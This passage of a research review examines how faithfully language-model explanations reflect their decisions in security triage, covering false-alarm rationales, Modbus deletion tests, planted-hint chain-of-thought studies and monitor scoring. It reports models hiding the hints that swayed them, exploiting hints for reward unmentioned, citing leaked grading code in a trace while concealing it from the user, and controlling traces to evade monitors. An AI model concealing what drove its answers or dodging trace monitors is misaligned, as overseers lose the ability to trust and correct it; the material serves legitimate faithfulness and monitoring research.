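To check the judge's ratings, two of the researchers rated 30 of the explanations. Their agreement with each other, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.409, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.575, and 28 of its 30 ratings were within one point of that consensus. Its ratings were 0.2 points lower than theirs on average. The judge is reliable enough to separate poor explanations from good ones, but the gap between 4.23 and 4.42 is too small to mean much. Two of the models being tested also served as judge and as author of the reference accounts. This could have favoured Gemini, but there is little sign that it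 did, since Llama 4 had the highest or joint highest score in every task.

A more serious limitation is that the judge scored only explanations of attacks the model had correctly found. GPT-5 and Llama 4 both averaged a perfect 5.00 for lateral movement, but GPT-5 had found only 2 of the 24 attacks and Llama 4 only 5. A model that reports only the most obvious attacks will tend to explain them well. Missed attacks may have no explanation to score, because the models did not have to report activity they considered harmless. In the three tasks where only about a quarter of the reports were right, the average also excluded the explanations for the wrong ones.

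### How the models justified false alarms

Anand and colleagues read the explanations for 19 false alarms in the OpTC data, each raised by at least four of the five models. The explanations cited facts from the logs accurately. In 18 of the 19 cases they relied heavily on the names of files, programs or scheduled tasks, and in 17 they relied on the order of events, such as one program starting another.

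In one case, GPT-5 mini singled out three scripts: invis.vbs, in the folder C:\ncr\outlook, and login_keys_64bit.bat and popup_keys_64bit.bat. It concluded that the names strongly suggested the theft of passwords or keystrokes. But "ncr" matches the initials of the National Cyber Range, the test facility that hosted the exercise. According to DARPA's *Operationally Transparent Cyber (OpTC)*, the machines there ran programs that imitated office workers, for instance by sending email and editing documents. The scripts were probably part of that automation. Anyone who worked at the range would have recognised the folder, but the prompt gave the models no background on the network.

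Four of the 19 alarms were more reasonable. They involved activity that could worry a real security team, such as turning off system integrity checks, and counted as false only because the organisers had labelled that part of the data benign. The 19 are also unusual, since another 350 false alarms each came from only one or two models. The researchers did not analyse the reasons for those 350 in the same way, so reliance on names may be less common among them. The researchers suggest combining several models to filter out errors that the models don't share, but did not test how many real attacks this would also remove.

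An earlier study helps to separate the ways in which such explanations go wrong. Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues (2025), in *eX-NIDS*, gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 summaries of network connections, told them that a detector had flagged the traffic as malicious, and asked them to explain why. They found three types of error:

- Invented values: the explanation cites a figure that is not in the data.
- Misunderstood fields: the model mistakes what a field measures, for example by reading a speed in bits per second as bytes per second.
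- Misread significance: the value is real but the model draws the wrong conclusion from it. Llama 3 called source port 54611 unusual, although computers routinely pick such ports for outgoing connections.

Houssel and colleagues then added definitions of the fields, the history of the addresses and other background to the prompt. Two experts rated explanations of 50 malicious connections and counted an explanation as correct only if every argument in it was sound. The background raised the share of correct explanations from 40% to 80% for GPT-4, but only from 26% to 36% for Llama 3. Yet 90% of Llama 3's explanations now contained no invented information, and all of its explanations used the fields properly. In the AuditBench false alarms, too, the models cited accurate facts but misinterpreted them. An analyst who checks only whether the cited log lines exist will miss this kind of error.

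### What a good explanation predicts

AuditBench gives little support for the trust an analyst may place in a model's next report after reading several accurate accounts of real attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations of exfiltration averaged 4.00 out of 5 when it had found a real theft, but 37 of its 44 reports in that task were false alarms. The analyst may also find it hard to recognize a false alarm from its text, because unusual names and chains of programs are also common in real attacks. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong.

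The scores measure correctness, not faithfulness, because the judge compared each explanation only with the documented attack. The study also does not show that the file names caused the false alarms. The names are prominent in the explanations, but nobody tested whether the models would have dismissed the same activity if the files had different names.

One result suggests that the models' explanations omit the influence of log format. The researchers gave the models some scenarios in both raw and condensed form. With condensed logs, Gemini 2.5 Pro found four of the five persistence attacks in the researchers' own recordings and raised eight false alarms, whereas with raw logs it found all five and raised none. In the scenarios available in both forms, the five models raised 75 false alarms, only one of which occurred with both raw and condensed logs. The activity was the same, so the format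 must have influenced many of these verdicts, but an explanation that cites only suspicious events does not mention it.

A direct test of explanations that cite file names would be to rename invis.vbs to something ordinary, change nothing else and run the model again. If the alarm disappeared, that would show the name was a real cause of the verdict. AuditBench contains no attacks designed to evade the models, for example by using ordinary file names.

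## Industrial control traffic: removing the evidence the model cites

AuditBench did not establish whether the file names in the models' explanations had caused their false alarms. Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of causal link in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*. They had a model cite the parts of a message that supported its verdict, deleted those parts and asked for a new verdict.

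The messages came from industrial networks running Modbus, a protocol that control computers use to read measurements from equipment and send it commands. GPT-4o labelled each message "normal" or "critical" so that an operator could review the critical ones.

### Six fields and two calls

Kong and colleagues reduce each message to six short tokens. This invented example contains two tokens that they mention:

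DIR:C2S FC:129 UNIT:U1 LEN:B2 IAT:B3 EX:0

- DIR is the direction. C2S means from the control computer to a device, and S2C means a reply.
- FC is the function code, which names the operation. Code 3 reads stored values, and code 5 switches an output on or off.
- UNIT identifies the device.
- LEN is the length of the message's contents, in bands.
- IAT is the time since the previous message, from B0 (immediate) to B4 (a long silence).
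- EX is an error code, where 0 means no error.

Devices use function codes from 128 upwards only to report errors, so a control computer has no reason to send 129.

In the first call, GPT-4o receives the string and a prompt with a few examples and some principles: reading is usually normal, commands that change equipment are suspicious without clear context, and a malformed function code is immediately critical. The model returns a verdict, its confidence and a one-sentence rationale.

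The second call gives the same model the string and the verdict, which it cannot change. The model must copy the tokens that support the verdict and propose one token change that would reverse it. In the example, it might cite FC:129 and IAT:B3 and propose changing FC:129 to FC:003, an ordinary read request.

The citations are therefore a reconstruction, and the tests measure how well they match the model's behaviour in the first call. The tests do not cover the one-sentence rationale.

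### Detection accuracy

Kong and colleagues compared GPT-4o, which had only its prompt, with four detectors trained on labelled traffic: LightGBM, which combines many decision trees; logistic regression; a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), a type of neural network; and DistilBERT, a small language model. The traffic came from two public datasets, CIC and LeMay.

| Detector | CIC accuracy | CIC recall | LeMay accuracy | LeMay recall |
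|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.42% | 96.25% | 98.22% | 100% |
| LightGBM | 97.56% | 88.24% | 99.93% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 96.69% | 86.12% | 99.65% | 100% |
| KAN | 97.18% | 87.29% | 99.72% | 99.66% |
| DistilBERT | 97.39% | 87.91% | 99.65% | 99.50% |

On LeMay, GPT-4o caught every critical message but made about 25 times as many errors as LightGBM, all of them false alarms. Its scores imply that it flagged about 4% of normal messages. At that rate, a working plant would get about 40,000 false alarms per million routine messages.

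GPT-4o's apparent win on CIC is doubtful because the reported results are inconsistent. The share of test messages that were critical can be calculated from accuracy, recall and F1. It comes to about 41% from GPT-4o's scores but 20% to 22% from the trained detectors' scores, although Kong and colleagues write that all five were tested on the same set. They also write that most of GPT-4o's errors were false alarms, but its CIC scores imply that nearly all were missed critical messages.

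The labels are also coarse, because every message sent during an attack counts as critical, including routine readings.

### Three tests of the cited tokens

Two of the tests come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Let x be the whole input, E the part that the explanation cites, and p the probability that the model assigns to its original answer. ERASER defines:

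sufficiency = p(x) − p(E)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without E)

If the cited part drove the answer, the first number should be close to zero, because the cited part alone would support the answer almost as well as the whole input. The second number should be large.

Kong and colleagues look mainly at the verdict rather than a probability, call the second test "necessity", and add a test of the proposed edit. In the table, f is the verdict from the first call and x′ is the string after the edit.

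| Test | What the model receives in the example | Condition for success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | FC:129 IAT:B3 | f(E) = f(x), so the verdict stays "critical" | 95.64% |
| Necessity | DIR:C2S UNIT:U1 LEN:B2 EX:0 | f(x without E) ≠ f(x), so the verdict becomes "normal" | 73.15% |
| Single edit | DIR:C2S FC:003 UNIT:U1 LEN:B2 IAT:B3 EX:0 | f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the verdict becomes "normal" | 23.43% |

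A verdict counts toward the sufficiency figure only if the model's stated confidence also did not fall. The necessity figure combines very different results for the two verdicts. Deleting the cited tokens reversed 95.27% of the "critical" verdicts but 44.19% of the "normal" ones. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 298 verdicts, in which 161 of 169 critical verdicts and 57 of 129 normal ones changed.

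The single edit is harder than the other tests because the model has to predict its own verdict on a new input. In the example, the edited message still contains IAT:B3, which might be enough to keep the verdict at "critical".

Other models have similar trouble. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with few enough possible inputs to record a model's answer to every one. In one task, seven models judged whether a person of a given age and education earns more than $50,000. When asked for any change to the input that would reverse their answer, the models gave one that worked 97% of the time on average. When they were asked for the smallest such change, only 36% of their answers worked, mostly because they changed the input too little.

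GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger model might do better, although the evidence is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models and found that the share of successful edits rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its success. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that when models named their key reasons before editing, their edits overlapped more with the words that people had marked as important but reversed the answer less often.

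### Reasons for flagging and reasons for dismissing

The necessity results suggest that the model's reasons for dismissing traffic are less closely tied to its verdicts than its reasons for flagging it. In 72 of the 129 normal verdicts, the model reached the same verdict without the tokens it had cited. So an operator who reads that a message is normal because it is an ordinary read request can't assume that a different request would have raised an alarm. Unreliable reasons are a bigger problem for dismissed traffic than for flagged traffic, because dismissed traffic may get no further review.

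Part of the difference may come from the task. One bad field can make a message critical, whereas a normal verdict depends on nothing looking wrong. If the function code, the timing and the error field all look routine, deleting one leaves two others that support the verdict. A small effect can therefore mean that the explanation is unfaithful or that the remaining input carries the same information. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes this ambiguity for a related test, in which researchers retrain the model after deleting words.

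The tokens the model cited seem to have influenced its verdicts, including many of the normal ones. After the deletions, the model gave the verdict "normal" to 95% of the messages it had first called critical, but to only 56% of those it had first called normal. The model might also tend to call any incomplete message normal, which would reverse critical verdicts and preserve normal ones whatever it had cited, but that tendency alone would have produced similar shares in both groups.

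### Messages that could not exist

Every real Modbus message has a function code, so the model may react differently to a missing code than to a harmless one. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of difference in models recommending a financial adviser to a client. Replacing the fact the model had ranked as its most important reason with a very different but valid value changed the recommendation 61.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% when the replacement was "[UNKNOWN]". The equivalent test for Modbus would be to replace FC:129 with several valid codes in turn.

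In an extreme case, a classifier's treatment of incomplete inputs can determine the whole result. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that changing only how a classifier handled inputs with words removed raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65 on one dataset, while the classifier's F1 stayed the same.

Deleting random tokens as a comparison would show how much of the effect in the Modbus study comes from deletion itself. ERASER includes such a baseline. For one classifier of film reviews, removing random words lowered the probability of the original answer by 0.058 on average, while removing words chosen by LIME, a common method for finding influential inputs, lowered it by 0.187. Kong and colleagues report no random baseline. It would matter a great deal with only six tokens, because a random choice of three would include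 the function code half the time.

The tests also don't show whether the model left out a more important token. The hint experiments in the next section test for this kind of omission in reasoning traces. Pawar and colleagues checked for it by changing the factors that a model had not cited. In one of their tasks, models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families rated how risky a chatbot prompt was and named their three main reasons. In 25.8% of responses, an uncited factor affected the rating more than the weakest cited one did. In the adviser task, which has 18 factors to choose from, this happened in 57.6% of responses.

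The small input probably helped GPT-4o in the Modbus study. The prompt describes which kinds of token are risky, so the second call can find the influential tokens by applying much the same rules as the first. An agent that has read thousands of log lines doesn't have such a short list to work from.

The six-field string also omits the address and value in a command, which an operator would most want to know. An attacker's command to open a circuit breaker and an engineer's command to open it for maintenance could produce identical strings, and then no explanation based on the string could show which was the attack. The tests would not reveal this problem because they measure faithfulness, not correctness, so a false alarm can pass all three.

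### Computing the verdict from the claims

Another approach is to build the system so that the stated reasons produce the verdict. ERASER describes models in which one component selects passages and a second answers from those passages alone, and calls them inherently faithful. Choi (2026), in *MARS*, applies a similar idea to malware. A language model reads evidence about a program file, such as its text strings, its digital signature and the system functions it uses, and writes a list of claims. Each claim has one of eleven categories and a severity from 1 to 5. A fixed rule outside the model then computes a score:

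score = sum over all claims of (category weight × severity multiplier)

Suppose the model makes three claims about a file.

| Claim | Category weight | Severity | Multiplier | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It uses functions that can insert code into other programs | 2.2 | 4 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| It may start automatically with the computer | 2.0 | 3 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| It has a trusted signature | −1.5 | 2 | 0.75 | −1.125 |

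The file's score is 3.625. Choi set the thresholds separately for each model. For GLM-5.2, a file is "suspicious" at 3.025 or above and "malicious" at 6.05 or above, so this one is suspicious. Without the second claim, the score would be 1.625 and the verdict would be "benign". An analyst can work this out by subtraction, without calling the model again or showing it an unnatural input.

By design, the recorded categories and severities fully determine the verdict. Choi recomputed 9,456 stored verdicts from their claims and reproduced every one, including 2,366 from two models that their provider had since withdrawn.

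It does not guarantee that the claims are true, and Choi did not have experts check them. It also does not explain why the model gave the first claim a severity of 4. The rule scores claims by their category and ignores their wording, so the sentence an analyst reads has no effect on the score, even if it contradicts the category.

The verdicts can also change from run to run, because the model may write different claims each time. Choi ran GLM-5.2 ten times on each of 30 Windows files. When the verdict came from applying the fixed rule to the model's claims, the decision whether to raise an alert was the same in all ten runs for 19 files, compared with 27 when the model gave its verdict directly.

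The direct verdicts were also more accurate, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points depending on the model. Choi tested both methods with six models on 1,195 Windows and Linux files, giving each model the same evidence both times. The accuracy scores are weak evidence of how well the models understand malware, since a simple classifier using five basic facts, such as file size and processor type, did slightly better on the Windows files than the direct verdicts did on average. The categories and fixed weights probably discard information that a model can use when it decides directly, although the two methods also differed in their prompts and thresholds.

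The claim-based method was also easier to mislead by hiding evidence. When Choi removed web addresses and other telltale fields, recall fell by 29.2 percentage points for the claim-based method and by 10.0 for direct verdicts.

A fixed rule can do better when it uses a measurement instead of a model's claims. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) gave small open models the outputs of four attack detectors, some of them falsified, together with an independent check that compared the traffic with known examples. In one version of the system, the models adopted a false label in 307 cases. The check supported the true label in all 307, yet the models cited it as support for the false label in 88% of their reasons.

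A rule based on the same number never adopted a false label, but it sometimes gave no decision. In a simpler version of the system, with three of the four detectors falsified, the rule was right in 80% to 83% of cases and the models in 84% to 88%. Both depended on the quality of the check. When Zhang mislabelled some of the known examples and left all four detectors intact, accuracy fell roughly in line with the check's accuracy.

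## Planted hints: whether reasoning models report what changed their answer

To catch the kind of omission that the Modbus tests could miss, experimenters must already know one thing that changed the answer, and the easiest way is to plant it. They ask a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, its reasoning trace should mention the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls this the simplest test of faithfulness that needs no access to a model's internals.

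### The test and a worked count

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on twelve openly available reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each question, Young picked one of the three wrong options at random and used six different hints, each pointing to that option. Every model answered every question once without a hint and once with each hint, for a total of 41,832 runs (12 × 498 × 7).

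A hint counts as having influenced the model if the answer without it was something else and the answer with it is the hinted option. The score is then

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

Suppose a model answers A to a chemistry question, but answers C when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. The case counts as faithful if, in its trace, the model gives the professor's opinion as a reason, and as unfaithful if it derives C from chemistry alone. Cases where the model stays with A or moves to B are excluded.

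Five of the six hints add text to the prompt. They changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of those that contained them. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an acknowledgement of the hint in 7,161 of those traces (69.7%). The sixth hint, which moves the target to option A, changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of this count.

| What the hint tells the model | Answers changed | Acknowledged |
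|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A metadata tag lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged social pressure least often and rule-breaking most often. Overall acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B have about the same number of parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

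The method predates reasoning models, as Young recounts. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these changed models' answers without appearing in the traces. In the same year Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after the first few lines of a trace as after all of it, the remaining lines did not affect the answer. The traces' effect on answers varied a lot between tasks. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the six kinds of hint in 2025 and reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit such hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

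### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost twice the earlier one. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed since, but the measured rate also depends heavily on how the traces are judged. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. A list of 38 keyword patterns gave a rate of 74.4%. The same list, with a panel of three language models judging the traces it missed, gave 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 alone gave 69.7%.

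The gap is widest for the professor's opinion, where the patterns and panel together classified 97.3% of traces as faithful and Sonnet classified 53.9% as faithful. Nearly all of the difference comes from 883 traces that mention the professor but that Sonnet classified as not basing the answer on the professor's opinion. The models' ranking also depends on the classifier, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the twelve by one method and seventh by the other.

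Sonnet's stricter standard is closer to what "faithful" means here. In those 883 cases, the answer switched when the hint appeared, so a trace that includes the professor's view but justifies C on other grounds omits the deciding factor. A bare mention still has some value because it shows that the model noticed the hint and gives readers something to check.

Even judges with the same instructions can disagree about whether a trace is faithful. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* describes a rerun of the Anthropic test on thirty models, carried out with an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. One question concerned an 87-year-old patient who understands her condition and refuses insulin. The prompt also contained what looked like leaked grading code, which accepted only option B, to ask a court to appoint a guardian. In its trace, DeepSeek-R1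 repeatedly concluded that C, respecting her refusal, was right. It wrote that it shouldn't rely on the code, later considered going along with it, and ended on C, but then answered B. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the trace faithful because the model seemed to switch because of the code, while Claude 3 Opus judged it unfaithful because the model argued against using the code. In the reply that a user would read, DeepSeek-R1 defended B by saying that a guardian would ensure an independent evaluation, and did not mention the code.

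### Traces and final answers

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) measured how often this last pattern occurs in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. Young searched the traces and final answers separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
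| Trace omits it | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

Someone who could read both the model's reasoning and its answer would find a sign of the hint in 88% of cases, compared with 33% for someone who could read only the answer. SOC analysts often see only the answer.

The size of this gap is less certain than its direction. The keyword lists include ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can turn up by chance in a trace of several thousand words. This probably inflated the count for the hint about an earlier conversation. The search found hint words in the trace alone in 72.2% of those cases, but Sonnet found a real acknowledgement in only 35.5%. The prompt also asked the models only to select an option, so some answers may have been too short to mention anything. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in none of its 819 answers. A triage agent that has to write a justification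 might disclose more.

### Easy and hard questions

A hint test shows what a trace leaves out. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether the steps in a trace affect the answer by inserting errors. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. In an arithmetic problem, they might change a 2 to a 7. If the model still reaches the right answer, the altered step did not determine it. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google.

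| Questions | Accuracy without interference | Answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model mostly ignored its written reasoning on questions that were easy for it, but often followed the error on hard ones. The three rows are not strictly comparable, because the GSM8K errors were altered numbers or operations and those in the other two rows were false statements. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations. False statements in GSM8K misled the model only 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers in a hard arithmetic task misled it 64.5% of the time, so difficulty matters for both kinds of error. The kind of error also matters, and more than their summary suggests, because false statements misled the model at most 24.2% of the time on the same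 arithmetic task.

Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. A small DeepSeek model trained to reason followed errors less often, and difficulty affected it less. All three models are weak by current standards, and "hard" here means hard for the model being tested. A stronger model would find more of these questions easy and might depend on its trace for fewer of them.

Jia and Mu conclude that monitoring a trace fails on easy tasks because the trace carries no information about the answer, and on hard tasks because the error spreads before anyone can step in. The second reason doesn't apply to every use, since a SOC can require that a person or another model read the trace before the agent isolates a machine. Their comparison of the altered step with a false tool result or planted text is more worrying for security. It suggests that an agent may be easiest to mislead in difficult investigations,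 where it depends most on what it has written so far.

### Measurements on frontier models

Anthropic stopped relying on hint tests for its newer models. In its system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release, it explained that recent Claude models rarely use the hints, which leaves too little to measure. But in the thirty-model rerun, all ten Claude models still followed hints, though the newer ones did so less often than the models Anthropic tested in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never adopted a user's wrong suggestion. However, after ten examples in which a black square marked the chosen option, it followed the square to a wrong answer on 24% of the questions where this was possible.

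In the rerun, all thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because a model given a right hint may solve the question on the second attempt without needing the hint. The median gap was still 19 points when the comparison excluded questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint. Young used only wrong hints, so Young's acknowledgment rates may be too optimistic where hints are usually right.

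OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and they rarely mentioned the hints. However, for these and other recent commercial models, the judge saw only a summary of the reasoning trace, which may have left out mentions of the hints.

OpenAI can read the full traces of its own models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes tests in which a second model, the monitor, reads a trace and judges whether a planted change influenced the answer. The monitor's score, g-mean², combines the share of influenced answers it catches with the share of uninfluenced answers it clears. If the score is the product of the two shares, as the name implies, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72.

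Averaged over these and other monitoring tests, GPT-6 Astra's traces were less informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most trace lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces, some of them empty. In a health test built around a patient's opinion, longer traces did not remove this difference. The planted change shifted Astra's answers, but the trace contained what looked like an independent rationale. Even so, Astra's final answers in that test mentioned the planted change more often than Sol's did, the reverse of the usual pattern in Young's data. A SOC that wants to know what influenced a verdict would therefore benefit from keeping both the trace and the final answer.

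OpenAI also found that Astra has much more control over its trace than Sol does. In traces of roughly 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), Astra followed instructions about the trace, such as avoiding certain keywords, 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

### What a missing hint shows

According to Young, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that traces can be informative even when they are unfaithful in this sense. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) attributes to METR's Sydney Von Arx and to Emmons and colleagues the related point that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model needs no reasoning to copy an answer from a hint, so hint tests examine traces under about the least favourable conditions. The error-insertion results fit this view, as does OpenAI's finding that Astra does not seem able to hide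 reasoning that a task requires, even when instructed to evade a monitor.

This reassurance weakens as models improve, because OpenAI also reports that Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing any trace. For simple hints, the trace may also come too late to matter. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises 2026 results by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used a model's internal activity before it had written a word to predict whether it would use a hint. Their predictions were as good as those of a monitor that read the whole trace.

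Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and consider the existing tests unsuitable for explanations that language models write about themselves. They have three objections:

- The same prompt can produce different answers and explanations from one run to the next.
- A trivial edit, such as the removal of a comma, can change an answer.
- A model may answer from what it learned in training even after the relevant evidence has gone, and may behave oddly when the altered text looks unnatural.

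The first two objections apply to hint tests, since some of the switches could be chance. In the thirty-model rerun, Claude Opus 4.1 gave the right answer about 31% of the time when it was asked again, without hints, about questions it had got wrong. Experimenters can measure this chance switching by repeating runs and making neutral edits, so these objections seem to call for better controls rather than giving up the tests. The third objection is more damaging to tests that delete evidence than to hint tests, because hints usually leave the question intact.

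Human review of the traces is not an adequate substitute. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful, using signs such as skipped steps. They judged the trace unfaithful for 185 of 790 correct answers (23%) and 204 of 393 wrong ones (52%). This link between accuracy and faithfulness is closer than the one RFEval found, but it may partly reflect the method, because reviewers can detect incoherence, which is more likely when the answer is wrong, but not an influence that a coherent trace omits.

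### Training models to report hints

Developers can also train models to disclose such influences. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did so as follows:

1. The model answers a question with a cue, such as an expert's opinion, and again without it.
2. A second model reads the trace from the version with the cue and predicts the answer without it.
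3. If the prediction is right, the trace counts as faithful. If it is wrong, the first model rewrites its trace to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts at a version that allows a correct prediction.
4. Training makes the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely.

If the first model writes in its trace that it chose B because of the expert, the second model can predict that the answer would have been different without that cue. That prediction is wrong if the first model would have chosen B anyway, so it can't succeed by crediting the cue every time.

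The training raised a monitor's score for detecting the influence of cues by about 35 points out of 100, and it worked on models of up to 235 billion parameters. But the gain was only 2 points when the second model had to predict answers to more varied rewordings of a question, and the improvement did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer. That could matter in security, where an attacker usually wants to steer the agent away from the verdict "attack". The training also does not stop the model from following cues as much as before, so a SOC would learn that a label had swayed the agent but would still have to correct the agent's reliance on such labels.

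### Labels in a security alert

Most of these results come from exam-style questions, so applying them to a SOC is an inference. But the planted hints fairly closely resemble a severity label, a vendor's verdict or a colleague's note that a similar alert was harmless. Each is a short piece of text that suggests an answer and that a model can use without reasoning. The colleague's note is also rather like the hint about an earlier conversation, which models acknowledged least.

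Unlike a planted hint, a severity label is legitimate evidence, so an agent can give it some weight as long as the analyst knows. In Young's study, models were most likely to acknowledge hints that involved rule-breaking, so they may mention an ordinary label less often than the study's average suggests.

An experiment could settle this by replaying alerts whose true cause is known. The experimenter would give the agent two versions of each alert that differ only in the severity label, "high" or "low", as in the invented laptop alert. A control pair would differ only in something irrelevant, such as the ticket number. The agent would handle each version ten times, and the experimenter would record the majority verdict.

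Suppose the test contains 200 alerts from real attacks, and the agent escalates 40 of them when the severity label is "high" but dismisses them when it is "low". In the control pair, 4 verdicts change in the same direction, so the label probably caused about 36 of the 40 changes. If 10 of the 40 written dismissals state that the low severity influenced the decision, the acknowledgement rate is 25%, or at most 28% after allowing for chance. The experimenter would calculate this rate separately for traces and for stated reasons, and have more than one judge read them.

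If an agent searches the logs itself, the label can also change what it looks for. Google's triage agent, for instance, ends an investigation early when an alert looks low-risk. An agent might then justify its decision by saying, truthfully, that it found no sign of an attack, even though it stopped searching because of the label. To separate the label's effect on the search from its effect on how the agent judges the evidence, the experimenter could compare the searches recorded under each label, then repeat the test with a fixed set of log entries and no further searching allowed.

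## Alert triage: what agents do when a search finds nothing

An agent's searches can find nothing even when an attack is under way. Tsegai and colleagues measured how often agents then dismiss the alert. In their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, the agent must decide what to look up and when it has enough evidence. The mail login alert in the first section comes from this benchmark.

### Five ways to investigate

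Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded logs through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts. Attacks caused 225 of them. Of those, 126 came from an attacker guessing folder names on a web server to see which existed, and 94 came from scans for weak points in WordPress, a program for running websites. Three came from a scan of network services and two from an attacker gaining administrator rights.

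OpenAI's GPT-4.1 investigated every alert in five ways, with the same search tools each time. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| Approach | How it works | Attacks caught | Attacks dismissed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | The agent makes up to three tool calls and gives its verdict in one pass. | 134 | 91 | 1 | 0.744 |
| ReAct | The agent makes up to five calls, choosing each one after reading the last result. | 109 | 116 | 15 | 0.625 |
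| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct investigations vote on the verdict. | 103 | 122 | 3 | 0.622 |
| Self-Refine | The agent investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict. | 110 | 115 | 65 | 0.550 |
| Chain-of-Verification | The agent investigates, writes checking questions, answers them and revises its verdict. | 67 | 158 | 69 | 0.371 |

The models in AuditBench mostly erred by raising too many alarms, but these agents make the more dangerous mistake of dismissing real attacks. Even the best approach dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. More computation did not help. Chain-of-Verification used about 33,000 tokens per alert, compared with about 5,000 for Direct-Prompt.

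The five approaches often missed different attacks, so a SOC could catch 199 of the 225 (88%) by escalating every alert that at least one approach escalated. It would also have to review 143 benign alerts and run five investigations of every alert.

### Dismissal after an empty search

ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. Direct-Prompt dismissed 80.0% and 27.6%, respectively.

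These rates imply that each approach missed 47 attacks after finding some records. In investigations that found nothing, ReAct missed 69 attacks and Direct-Prompt missed 44, which accounts for the entire 25-attack difference between their totals. ReAct's extra searches may even have caused it to miss attacks. It escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when no search had come back empty, but 11.9% after two empty results.

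"Nothing found" reads like a good reason to close an alert. The agent reports that it looked for other activity from the same address and saw none. An analyst who runs the same search will get the same result, and a careful colleague might have written the same sentence. The statement is correct, but how much it should count depends on how often that search would also come back empty during an attack:

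odds of an attack after the search = odds before × P(empty if attack) / P(empty if benign)

Suppose that 18% of alerts are attacks, as in this sample, and that a search finds nothing for 5% of attacks and 80% of benign alerts. An empty result then lowers the probability of an attack from 18% to 1.4%, so closing the alert is reasonable. If the search finds nothing for 20% of attacks and 20% of benign alerts, the probability stays at 18%.

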